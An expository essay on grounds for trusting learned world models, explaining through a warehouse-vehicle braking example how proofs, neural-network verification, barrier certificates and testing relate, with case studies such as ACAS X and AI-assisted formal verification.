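# Proof and testing as grounds for trusting a learned world model

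## What a learned world model contains and what it means to trust one

A world model describes, in a form a computer can use, how the state of an environment changes in response to actions. It takes the present state and an action and returns the next state or, where the outcome is uncertain, a probability distribution over next states. Robots, game-playing programs and process controllers use world models to compare actions before taking any of them. A planner simulates many sequences of actions with the model and picks the one with the best predicted result. A world model is learned if at least some of its content comes from data.

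In 1943, before the term "artificial intelligence" existed, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people carry a "small-scale model" of reality and test actions on it before taking them, as Zhang, Wald and colleagues recount in *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (2026). *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the machine-learning usage to an early control system by Schmidhuber, in which one module learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. It defines a world model as a conditional probability, p_θ(s′, o′, r | s, a), which is the chance of next state s′, next observation o′ and reward r (a score for how well the task is going), given state s and action a. The subscript θ stands for the numbers set during training, and there may be one or billions of them.

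### A vehicle that has to stop

Take a warehouse vehicle moving at speed v when an obstacle appears ahead. For a reaction time τ it carries on at the same speed and covers vτ. Then it brakes with constant deceleration b. It comes to rest after v/b seconds, at an average speed of v/2, and so covers a further v²/(2b). The stopping distance is

d = vτ + v²/(2b).

The engineers know that τ is 0.5 s. They find b by running braking trials and choosing the average deceleration that best matches the recorded distances, which comes to 5 m/s². At 10 m/s the vehicle then covers 5 m before it brakes and 10 m while braking, 15 m in all. (At 5 m/s it needs only 5 m. Doubling the speed triples the distance.)

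This formula rests on a world model in the strict sense. The state is the vehicle's position, its speed and the time since the obstacle appeared; the action is to brake or not. Over a short interval Δt of braking, the speed falls by bΔt and the position advances by vΔt − bΔt²/2. Repeating this step until the speed reaches zero gives the same braking distance, v²/(2b). The variables and equations make up the model's formal structure, which its makers write down or fix in advance. The deceleration b is a fitted parameter, a number they choose to match data.

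### Three places for an error

Suppose the vehicle takes 17.5 m to stop from 10 m/s. The floor may be damp, reducing the true deceleration to 4 m/s² (5 + 100/8 = 17.5), in which case the fitted parameter b is wrong for this floor. Or the brake may deliver 5 m/s² below a speed of 5 m/s and only 3.75 m/s² above it (5 + 10 + 2.5 = 17.5). The model's structure is then wrong, because no single value of b gives the right distance at every speed, and trials at low speed would have given a value of exactly 5. Or the speed sensor may read 10 m/s when the vehicle is travelling at nearly 11 m/s. The equation and parameter are then correct, and the error is in measurement, the link between the model's variables and the world. The overshoot alone cannot show which error occurred, and each has a different remedy: refitting the parameter, rewriting the equation, or recalibrating the sensor.

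Measurement is the easiest to forget, since most people wouldn't consider it part of the model. Some recent designs handle it separately. In *Predictive Code Worlds* (2026), a robot's software agent writes three functions for each task: one turns an observation into named facts, another predicts what a movement should change, and the last defines the goal. *Scalable Identification of Physics-Based and Neural Dynamics from Partial Measurements* (Zhou and Köhler, 2026) uses one equation for how a racing car moves and another for what its sensors measure. It needs both because the measurements cover the car's forward speed and rate of turning but not its sideways speed, which the method must infer with the same model whose parameters it is fitting.

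*VisualPatchWorld* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) describes a system in which all three errors occurred. A language model writes six candidate programs for an environment, each with at most twelve named constants. A numerical optimiser fits the constants to recorded trajectories, and the system keeps the program that best predicts recordings held back from the fitting. In one test environment, a simulated two-link arm, the fingertip's position follows from the joint angles by trigonometry. One of the three language models never proposed a program containing that trigonometry, and no choice of constants could supply it. The planner succeeded in 16.4% of attempts, the same rate as with a dummy model in which nothing ever changes. In a block-lifting environment, the program's structure included grasping, but the recordings never showed how wide the gripper opened, so the optimiser produced a grasp radius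 of 0.40 m and planning got worse. When the system worked from camera images, the image-processing code confused the two ways an elbow can bend. Fixing that code raised success on the arm task from 54.8% to 100%, with no change to the program.

A fourth episode from the same work is more worrying, because the usual check, error on held-back data, barely revealed the problem. Two runs produced programs with the same law for the arm and nearly identical constants, but only one program stopped the elbow at its mechanical limit. The recordings seldom reached that limit, so the error hardly differed. Without the limit, though, the success rate fell to 82.8%, because the planner requested angles that the arm could not reach. Planners tend to find such gaps. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that optimisation can favour the very actions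 whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

### From written equations to neural simulators

World models differ in how much of their content a person can read. The most readable are hand-written equations with a few fitted coefficients. The stopping formula has one coefficient, and the physics-based model of the racing car in Zhou and Köhler's experiments has sixteen, most of which describe tyre grip.

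Programs written by language models come a little further along. No engineer supplied their structure, but an engineer can still read them line by line, run them and edit them. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) have a language model write the transition rule as ordinary code, but only for environments whose state is a list of named quantities such as counts, prices and flags. On three small test worlds, the accepted programs reproduced all 24 twenty-step sequences exactly, while a language model predicting the same sequences one step at a time completed none. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, describes code as verifiable and reusable but tied to one environment, whereas a model that absorbs the dynamics into network weights gains fidelity but loses verifiability.

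The next kind of model, often called a grey-box model, adds neural corrections to physics equations. Zhou and Köhler kept their car equations and added a small neural network to the calculation of the tyre forces, which raised the number of fitted parameters to 1,396 and cut the one-step prediction error on real track data by about 31%. *DynSSM* (2026), another vehicle model of this kind, lists actuator delay, tyre saturation, local variation in the road surface and measurement uncertainty among the effects that its physics layer may miss. *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, adds wrong parameter values and simplifying assumptions. These lists mix all three sources of error. The method is appealing because one correction can reduce errors from any of them, but the improved prediction doesn't show which fault has been corrected.

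Black-box neural simulators are at the far end. Each is a general-purpose network, and everything it has learned about the environment is in its weights. Some, such as the Dreamer family, compress observations into an internal state and predict how that state evolves. MuZero, a game-playing system, predicts only what its search uses. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates a visible scene that a user can walk around in. It is hard to establish from outside what these models retain about the physical world, and Zhang and colleagues warn against judging by looks, since a generated building can appear sound without having a stable structure. They report that Genie 3, at its release in 2025, kept a scene coherent for only a few minutes before objects began to shift or vanish. They also conclude that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for evaluating a world model for safety-critical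 use.

The line does not rank models by accuracy. In the racing-car comparison, the grey-box model predicted better than the pure physics model. The purely neural model did worst on new data, with an error about ten times its training error, though it had only three internal variables and might have done better with more. Models fitted to data can also come with guarantees. Ghosh (2026), in *Reduced-Order Models*, points to an early-2010s method for cooling data centres that learned a compact model of the air temperature from about a hundred measurement points. It came with analytical bounds on the model's error, worked out before the controller acted on any prediction. Ghosh concedes that such bounds covered only seconds and that engineers had to recalibrate their constants for each installation. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes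 joining the two ends of the line, with agents that refine a predictive model and build a formally analysable abstraction alongside it.

### Specification, verification, validation

People can sensibly trust a world model only for a stated use and within a stated operating domain, the range of conditions in which they mean to use the system, such as particular floors, particular loads and speeds up to 10 m/s. Wang and colleagues imagine a robot approaching a half-hidden obstacle. Its internal state loses track of the obstacle, the model predicts a clear path, the planner takes it, and a delay in execution leaves too little time to stop. Good average accuracy is not enough, because a model could go wrong in this way once a month and still have excellent average accuracy. Ghosh therefore proposes that, in systems that cannot be allowed to fail, for every proposed action the model must either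 predict the consequence within a certified tolerance or signal that it cannot.

Any such judgement needs a specification, a precise statement of which behaviour counts as acceptable. A specification might require that the vehicle, when travelling at 10 m/s or less, never reach a stationary obstacle that first appears more than 15 m ahead. Verification means showing by deduction that a model or system satisfies a specification. Validation means checking by observation that a model represents its target well enough for a stated use.

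The distinction between verification and validation came into simulation science and software engineering at about the same time. *Terminology for model credibility* (Schlesinger, Crosbie and colleagues, 1979) set out a standard vocabulary for a society of simulation specialists. It distinguishes reality, the conceptual model (the equations or governing relationships that purport to describe reality) and the computerised model (the program that implements the equations). Verification compares the program with the conceptual model. Validation compares the program with reality, within a "domain of applicability" and to an accuracy that suits the intended application. A program that computed v²/b where the formula has v²/(2b) would fail verification. A program that computed the formula correctly but used b = 5 on a damp floor would pass verification and fail validation.

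In 1979 the software engineer Barry Boehm published *Guidelines for verifying and validating software requirements and design specifications*. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* also credits him, in a 1984 work, with the slogan most engineers remember, which reduces verification to the question "am I building the product right?" and validation to "am I building the right product?"

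Both of these traditions accept testing as a means of verification. Formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs, uses the word more narrowly, to mean verification by deduction. The difference matters when an author calls a world model "verified". Schwoebel and colleagues accept a program once it parses, runs on a set of probe cases without breaking the declared invariants (conditions that must hold in every state) and, optionally, survives criticism by a second language model. They report that when a weak language model wrote the programs, every program passed the checks, but none reproduced the true rules in every branch. In the narrower sense these programs were not verified, since they had only passed tests of consistency with the declared invariants. The researchers add that any remaining errors lie in the specification and in perception.

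Someone who has a proof can supply it as a certificate, a mathematical object that a small, trusted program can check and whose validity implies the property in question. Certificates are useful because a proof may take enormous effort to find, while a few hundred lines of human-written code can suffice to check it. A user then needs to trust only the checker, even if an untrustworthy AI system produced the proof. A neural network's confidence score gives no such guarantee, and Ghosh calls uncalibrated confidence "a diagnostic, not a certificate".

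Schlesinger and colleagues asked for "certification documentation", a record of a model's purpose, domain, accuracy and supporting tests. The closest present-day equivalent is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case may draw on both proofs and tests.

### The three components of guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known proposal for combining these pieces. It uses "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches with three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee, ideally a checkable proof, that the system meets the specification relative to the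 world model. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot give enough assurance for the most capable systems. Critics dispute this, arguing that proofs cannot guarantee physical behaviour either.

Their formal definition is compact. Let S be the set of world states, A the set of actions and O the set of observations. A world model is a function

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)),

where Δ(O × S) denotes the probability distributions over pairs of an observation and a next state, and P denotes sets of these. For each state and action the model therefore returns a set of distributions, which may contain only one. The set leaves room for honest ignorance. If the engineers know only that b lies between 4 and 6 m/s², the model can include every value in that range, and the verifier has to deal with them all, including the one that gives 17.5 m. A specification assigns a number between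 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and a world model. The verifier computes or bounds that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would give if somebody succeeded in building it.

| Level | World model | Learned? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the implementation | No separate model to learn |
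| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Yes |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, tested against models that people have made | Yes |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Possibly, with experts auditing the result |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical law | Possibly, with formal verification afterwards |
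| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | No |

A causal model here represents what causes what, so it can be used to answer questions about interventions. A sound abstraction is a simpler model that allows every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly more. The black-box simulators belong at level 1. By the paper's reckoning, programs written by language models could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. A model's level therefore depends more on how it has been checked than on where it came from. The stopping formula, which has a readable structure and one measured coefficient, would probably come nearest to level 3.

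The scale leaves out feasibility. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that people may be unable to write by hand an accurate enough model of human users, the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem, and that machine learning must then supply it. The environments that are hardest to model therefore require the most learning, and their models are probably also the hardest to audit. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees among its research directions and describes them as still challenging to construct.

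The warehouse vehicle is a simpler case. Its world model is the pair of equations for reacting and braking, its specification is the sentence about obstacles more than 15 m ahead, and its verifier need only substitute numbers and note that d grows with v. An operator would like to hear that the vehicle will stop in time, a claim that combines mathematics with facts about a floor and a brake. It is a theorem that a constant deceleration b brings a vehicle to rest in a distance v²/(2b). Trials showed that this brake slows this vehicle at 5 m/s², but only on the floor and at the speeds tested. The assumption that the deceleration stays constant from 10 m/s to rest is harder to classify, because it is both a premise of the theorem and a claim about brake pads.

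## What can be proved about a model with fitted parameters

Inside a proof, constant deceleration is simply an assumption, and nobody has to defend it. The theorem about the warehouse vehicle is a conditional: if the vehicle carries on for τ seconds and then slows at a constant b, it stops within vτ + v²/(2b). Every proof about a world model has this form. With M for the model and φ for the specification, it establishes that

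if the environment follows M, then φ holds.

Such a result is a model-relative guarantee. Whether the environment does follow M is a separate matter, which no deduction from M can settle.

Formal methods usually tuck the condition into the notation. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, had a language model write driving instructions and converted them into a controller C, a small machine that picks an action in each state. They then ran a model checker, a program that searches every state of a finite model, to find out whether

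M ⊗ C ⊨ Φ.

The symbol ⊗ joins model and controller into one system, ⊨ means "satisfies", and Φ is a driving rule written in temporal logic, a notation for what must always or eventually happen. When a rule fails, the checker returns a counterexample, a sequence of states that breaks the rule. Yang and colleagues trained the language model to prefer instructions that satisfied more rules, and the share of rules satisfied rose from 60% to above 90%. They point out that the check assumes every action succeeds. M therefore doesn't include a car that brakes and keeps sliding, so the checker cannot return a counterexample in which that happens.

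M lists the possible transitions between states. Leaving some out makes a proof easier, because the controller has fewer situations to handle, but it can also hide faults in the controller. If an engineer forgets that a traffic light can fail, the checker will pass a controller that mishandles a dead signal. Yang and colleagues mention the cautious alternative of allowing a transition between every pair of states, but the check then takes far more computation.

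Fitted parameters enter through M. A theorem may cover every value a parameter could take, a range of values, or only the fitted value. An engineer has less to check afterwards if the theorem covers more values.

### Properties true for every parameter value

In the stopping formula, doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance for any positive value of b. An engineer can rely on this without measuring b, and can refit b repeatedly without redoing the proof.

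Designers of learned models sometimes build in such properties on purpose. Conservation of energy is the standard example. Take a frictionless mechanical system with position q and momentum p, and fix the structure of its model as

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p,  dp/dt = −∂H/∂q,

where H(q, p) is a neural network with any number of weights, trained until the equations reproduce recorded motion. Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski introduced this design in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2019). By the chain rule,

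dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(dq/dt) + (∂H/∂p)(dp/dt) = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0.

So H stays constant along every predicted trajectory. The proof doesn't depend on the weights, so a network with random weights conserves its H as exactly as a trained one. But the network's H matches physical energy only if the training went well, and a real system with friction doesn't conserve energy.

The theorem is also about differential equations, but a computer advances in steps. For a mass on a spring with energy H = (q² + p²)/2, the simplest stepping rule with step size h replaces q by q + hp and p by p − hq. Squaring the new values and adding them shows that each step multiplies H by 1 + h². With h = 0.1, the energy grows by 1% a step, and after 100 steps it is 2.7 times its initial value. Better stepping rules keep the drift small, but proving that they do requires analyzing the rules themselves.

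### Properties true for every value in a set

Suppose the engineers don't trust their single figure of 5 m/s² and will commit only to a deceleration between 4 and 6 m/s². They want to show that a gap of 17.5 m suffices at 10 m/s. With τ = 0.5 s the stopping distance is

d(b) = 5 + 50/b.

This falls as b rises, so its largest value on the interval is at b = 4, where d = 5 + 12.5 = 17.5 m. For every b from 4 to 6, the vehicle therefore stops within 17.5 m. (At b = 4 it stops with no clearance at all, so a prudent operator adds some.)

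The argument does not require constant deceleration. If b varies during braking but never drops below 4, then after t seconds of braking the speed is at most 10 − 4t, and the braking distance is still at most 12.5 m. The premise that the deceleration stays at or above 4 is much easier to believe of a brake pad than the premise that it is exactly 5. All that remains is to check that the deceleration stays within the range, using the trials that produced the range.

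A premise like this is sufficient but not necessary. The brake that weakens to 3.75 m/s² at high speed is outside the set, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but this brake also stops the vehicle in 17.5 m.

One proof can cover several uncertain quantities. Suppose the true speed is between 9.5 and 10.5 m/s, because the sensor is imperfect, and the reaction time is between 0.4 and 0.6 s. Stopping distance rises with speed and reaction time and falls with braking deceleration b, so it is longest at the highest speed, the longest reaction time and the lowest b. The distance there is 10.5 × 0.6 + 10.5²/8, or about 20.1 m, and no other combination can exceed it. In most models, the output doesn't always rise or always fall with each input. A tyre's grip, for example, rises with slip and then falls, so checking only the lowest and highest slip can miss the peak and doesn't prove a maximum.

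Wider sets also lead to more cautious results. If the engineers allowed b to go as low as 2 m/s², their premise would be safer, but the vehicle would need 30 m. Safe policy improvement, a technique that *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* recommends building on, involves the same trade-off. It keeps every world model consistent with the data so far and accepts a new policy only if it is provably no worse than the old one under all of them. In its usual form, it needs a great deal of data and does not scale beyond environments small enough for their states to fit in a table.

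### Properties of one trained network

Mathematical proof can apply to a model even when its parameters were fitted to data. Once training stops, the weights are definite numbers, and the network is an explicit function built from multiplications, additions and a few simple nonlinear operations. The most common of these nonlinear operations is ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. "Every input in this box gives an output below 1.5" is a mathematical statement about that function, so it is either true or false. Determining which is hard because the box contains infinitely many inputs, and sampling can't check them all.

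Bound propagation replaces the single input by a range and carries the range through the network layer by layer. Suppose a small network predicts how many metres to add to the stopping distance when the brakes are too hot or too cold. Its input x is the temperature, scaled to run from −1 to 1, and its output is

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Each ReLU term lies between 0 and 1, so the calculation bounds their sum between 0 and 2, and the proof fails even though the true maximum is 1. The bound is loose because the calculation treats the two terms as independent, when both depend on the same x and cannot both be large.

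Branch-and-bound fixes this by splitting the problem into cases. The second term is zero when x ≥ 0, and the first is zero when x ≤ 0. In both cases y is at most 1, and together they cover every input, so the property holds. If the engineers had asked for y ≤ 0.8, splitting would have led them towards a real counterexample at x = 1, where y = 1. For ReLU networks in exact arithmetic, enough splitting always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. But each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, and no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

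The best tools delay splitting by bounding each neuron's output with linear functions instead of constant ranges. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x, which proves that y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is at most 1 without any splitting.

### How large a network the tools can handle

An annual competition measures progress in verifying neural networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on seven tools and 25 sets of problems, 16 of them in the main track. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It settled 2,575 main-track problems, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082. Wooding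 (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, announced a seventh edition for July 2026.

The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, but the properties concern only small changes to one image, in some cases to a single pixel. The organisers of the vision transformer problem set had to make the networks shallow and narrow, with fewer than 80,000 parameters, and these classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Where a safety certificate has to hold across a whole state space, the networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters and the state has two to six variables. A learned model of a vehicle or a pump may well be small enough for such a certificate, but a world model that generates video is far too large.

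Verifiers are large programs with bugs, and some gave wrong verdicts even though a tool loses 150 points for a wrong verdict and earns only 10 for a right one. In one set of problems, every network has a deliberately hidden counterexample, so any tool that reports a proof there is faulty. As a longer-term goal, Kaulen and colleagues want tools to output their proofs for a separate checker, so that a verdict would come with a certificate.

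Rounding is a subtler problem, because proofs usually treat weights and inputs as real numbers, while deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 gives 0, while (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 gives 1. Different chips add in different orders, so they can get different results from the same network. In 2025 the organisers found, for the first time, counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another.

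They therefore scored the competition twice, the second time accepting counterexamples that came within a millionth of violating the property. The number of proofs credited to NeuralSAT, the runner-up, fell from 1,382 to 1,370, and CORA's fell from 926 to 908. α,β-CROWN kept all of its 1,493. The withdrawn proofs may be sound in exact arithmetic, but their margins are so thin that the result could depend on the hardware. The practical remedy is to prove the property with a larger margin, or to use bounds that allow for rounding at every step, as the tool PyRAT does.

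### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A planner chains hundreds of predictions, so it needs more than a bound on each one. Bounds carried from step to step tend to grow until they include every possible state. Barrier and Lyapunov functions avoid this step-by-step calculation. Each function assigns a number to every state, and a condition on the direction in which that number changes gives a guarantee for all future steps.

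A barrier function B proves that a system never enters an unsafe state. If the state x changes at the rate dx/dt = f(x), it is enough that

B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state,

B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state,

∇B(x)·f(x) ≤ 0 for every state.

The expression in the last line is the rate at which B changes as the system moves. Since B starts at or below zero and cannot increase, the system never reaches a state where B is positive.

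For the vehicle, let s be the remaining gap to the obstacle and v the speed, with the brakes already on. An unsafe state is one with s < 0. Try

B(s, v) = v²/8 − s.

When braking begins after the half-second delay, s = 12.5 and v = 10, so B = v²/8 − s = 0. In any unsafe state, s is negative, so B is positive. While the vehicle brakes, s decreases at the rate v and v decreases at the rate b, so B changes at the rate v(1 − b/4), which is never positive as long as b ≥ 4. B therefore stays at or below 0, and the vehicle never reaches an unsafe state. The proof doesn't require solving the equations of motion, and it holds even if the deceleration fluctuates, as long as it stays at or above 4 m/s². The formula for B is also a certificate that a reader can check in a minute.

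A Lyapunov function V proves that a system settles at a target state, which by convention is x = 0. Its conditions are

V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other state in a region around the target,

∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 for every other state in that region.

If the system starts in a bounded set of the form V < c that lies wholly inside the region where the Lyapunov function V decreases, then V keeps falling and the system approaches its equilibrium. For example, suppose a cruise controller corrects a speed error e at the rate de/dt = −ke. Then V = e² changes at the rate −2ke², which is negative for every positive k whenever e is not zero. The error therefore dies away whatever positive value the fitting gave k.

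When the model predicts probabilities, a weaker condition on B still limits the risk of reaching an unsafe state. Suppose B is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not increase on average from one step to the next. Then the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most B's starting value, so a starting value of 0.001 means a probability of at most one in a thousand.

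When a system is too complicated for anyone to guess a formula for V or B, researchers train a second neural network to serve as the function, then use a verifier of the kind entered in the competition to check the inequalities. Two of the problem sets that Kaulen and colleagues describe work this way. One contains safety certificates for nine control tasks, with the dynamics, the controller and the certificate merged into one network. The other concerns a quadrotor drone moving in two dimensions, and its designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. A verifier that succeeds on the drone problem proves that the controller stabilises a learned world model. The proof is as rigorous as one about hand-written equations, but it applies only to the network.

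### Aircraft that have to miss each other

The best-known proof of this type for an industrial system is about ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration. When another aircraft comes too close, the system tells the pilot to climb, to descend, or to avoid doing one of the two. Its advice comes from a very large table of scores. The developers computed the table in advance by optimising against a probabilistic model of how aircraft move, and nobody can confirm that it is safe just by reading it.

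Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, left the table aside at first. They wrote their own model as a hybrid system, one that combines continuous motion with sudden changes such as a new instruction. A collision, for their purposes, meant the two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Their assumptions were specific:

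- The aircraft close on each other at a constant horizontal speed.
- The intruder keeps its vertical speed.
- The pilot responds after a known delay, then accelerates vertically at no less than a known rate until the aircraft reaches the advised climb or descent, and holds it.

They used these to derive the positions from which following each instruction avoids a collision, and they proved the result with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems. The proof represents the delay, the acceleration and the size of the protected zone as symbols, so it still holds if any of their values change.

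The team then turned to the table. Because the safe positions were expressed as explicit formulas, a computer could compare them with the instruction that ACAS X gave in each of an enormous number of situations. The comparison revealed cases in which the instruction could lead to a collision even if the pilot followed it perfectly. Some of these were less serious because the system could still issue a second instruction in time, and the team later extended the theory to cover instructions that a later one can make safe. They worked closely with the developers and repeated the analysis on a newer version of the system.

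This division of labour suits learned systems well. Jeannin and colleagues did not have to prove anything about the optimisation that produced the table or trust the probabilities behind it, but they did have to assume that the intruder would keep a constant vertical speed. If the intruder changes its vertical speed, the guarantee no longer applies.

ACAS Xu, a related version for unmanned aircraft, has a neural form in which 45 small networks of 300 neurons each replace the table. These networks have become a standard test for verifiers. When researchers first posed the ten properties, some took days to check and some checks never finished; the 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each. But these properties only relate a network's inputs to its outputs. For example, one requires the score for "no threat" to stay below a threshold when the intruder is distant and slow. None of them covers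 whether aircraft collide, so proving that aircraft miss each other also requires a model of motion like the one Jeannin and colleagues wrote.

### A learned generator in place of the camera

Proof is harder for systems that use cameras, because no one has equations for what a camera will show. Even if an aircraft's position on a taxiway is known exactly, the picture also depends on the light, the tyre marks and the weather. Without a formula for the set of possible pictures, a verifier cannot bound it.

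Katz, Corso and colleagues (2022), in *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, proposed learning the set of plausible input pictures. Their controller is a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft using pictures of the runway. They trained a second network, a generator, on pictures from a flight simulator to turn the aircraft's state into a plausible picture of the view from that state. They then joined the generator to the controller, making one larger network that takes in the aircraft's state and puts out a steering command, with the picture as an internal layer.

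Kaulen and colleagues, who use the joined network as a test problem, report that it has only four inputs: the distance from the centre line, the heading error, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that stand for every other variation in the scene. With so few inputs, a proof can cover all their possible values. Katz and colleagues divided the states into small cells, bounded the steering command for each cell, and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards the centre.

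The proof covers only the pictures that the generator can produce. The generator has to represent everything a camera might see with two numbers, and the theorem does not apply to a picture it cannot produce, such as one with a fuel truck in it. Katz and colleagues acknowledged this and measured recall, the extent to which the generator's output covers the plausible pictures. This test supports the theorem's premise but is not part of the proof.

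Later work has mostly tried to tighten the bounds. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) also merged the aircraft's equations of motion into the network and unrolled several steps of the control loop into one large network, so the verifier loses less information between steps. On the taxiing problem, the older method's final set of reachable states was 175% larger than theirs. They also applied their method to an emergency braking system, for which the older method could not prove any state safe.

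The competition has its own braking problem, with generators that produce images of a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead and networks of up to 68 million parameters. The verifier must prove that a second network, trained together with the generator, correctly recovers the distance from the image. The calculation is demanding, but a successful proof shows only that the two networks are consistent with each other. Both could still misrepresent what a real camera would show at that distance.

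### The falling price of a proof

Until recently, the usual objection to proof was that it took too much work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) estimates that seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years, and CompCert, a verified compiler, about three. Few projects could spare that much labor, and it was certainly impractical for a learned model that changes every month.

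Language models have reduced the work needed to prove properties of software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which the language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from fuzz tests, which run a program on random inputs to try to crash it. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the team automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, so that "these random inputs did not crash it" became "no input of up to 64 MB crashes it". Claude then wrote proofs that the code met these specifications.

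The proofs total about 180 million lines, written for the proof checker Rocq. A typical program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. Nobody needs to read them, because Rocq checks every step. During this work, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed and prepared fixes for them.

Other projects support the same conclusion. Theorem's *lf-lean* reports that AI models translated 97% of the 1,276 statements in a logic textbook from one proof language to another and proved the translations correct. People solved six very hard statements in about two days, and the models then finished the rest. Theorem estimates that the proofs alone would have taken people two and a half years of work. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes AI agents that chose what to specify and also proved it. They produced over 1,200 theorems about three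 existing programs and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot.

These results are all conditional, even though nothing in them is fitted to data. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees hold only for 239 specified entry points, for inputs under 64 MB, and within a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. A program's surroundings can fail even when the program is correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzz testing of a verified compression library found a memory error in the runtime, the supporting software that the proof did not cover. One response is to include more of the system in the model. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a machine-checked proof about an entire Linux process at the level of machine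 instructions, which removes the need to trust the compiler.

For learned world models, automated proof should help most where the formal structure is code or equations. Schwoebel and colleagues accepted their AI-written transition rules after testing them on a set of probe cases; an AI prover could now attempt to show that such a rule preserves its invariants in every state. It could also verify the program that checks a barrier function, or the rounding in a simulator. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a company that sells formal verification, observe in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to writing the specification and choosing the model and its assumptions. The vehicle is an extreme case, since its proof takes a few lines of algebra and the one premise that is hard to establish is that the brake never delivers less than 4 m/s².

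## When a proof about the model holds in the environment

A proof that the vehicle stops within 17.5 m holds on a real floor if the real brake does only what the model allows. The model does not have to be accurate for this. It can omit most of what happens inside a brake and include behaviour no brake has ever shown, as long as it includes every behaviour that could lead to a collision.

### Models that allow too much

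Suppose the real state s of the vehicle includes its position, speed, brake temperature and tyre wear, as well as the moisture on the floor, while the model keeps only the speed and the gap to the obstacle. Let α(s) be the model state that corresponds to s. The model is a sound abstraction if, whenever the real system can go from s to s′ in one step, the model can go from α(s) to α(s′). Dalrymple and colleagues define the same idea for probabilistic systems. Any result we can get by taking a real step and then simplifying the state must also be one we can get by simplifying the state first and then taking a step in the model.

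Suppose someone has proved that the model, starting from α(s₀), never reaches an unsafe state, and that every unsafe real state corresponds to an unsafe model state. If the real system could go through s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, with sₙ unsafe, then the model could go through α(s₀), α(s₁), …, α(sₙ), and α(sₙ) would be unsafe too. That contradicts the proof, so the real system cannot reach an unsafe state from s₀.

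The vehicle's model is a sound abstraction if it allows any deceleration between 4 and 6 m/s² at every moment and the real brake stays within that range. Heat, wear and moisture change the deceleration, but the model needs no variables for them because it allows every deceleration they can produce.

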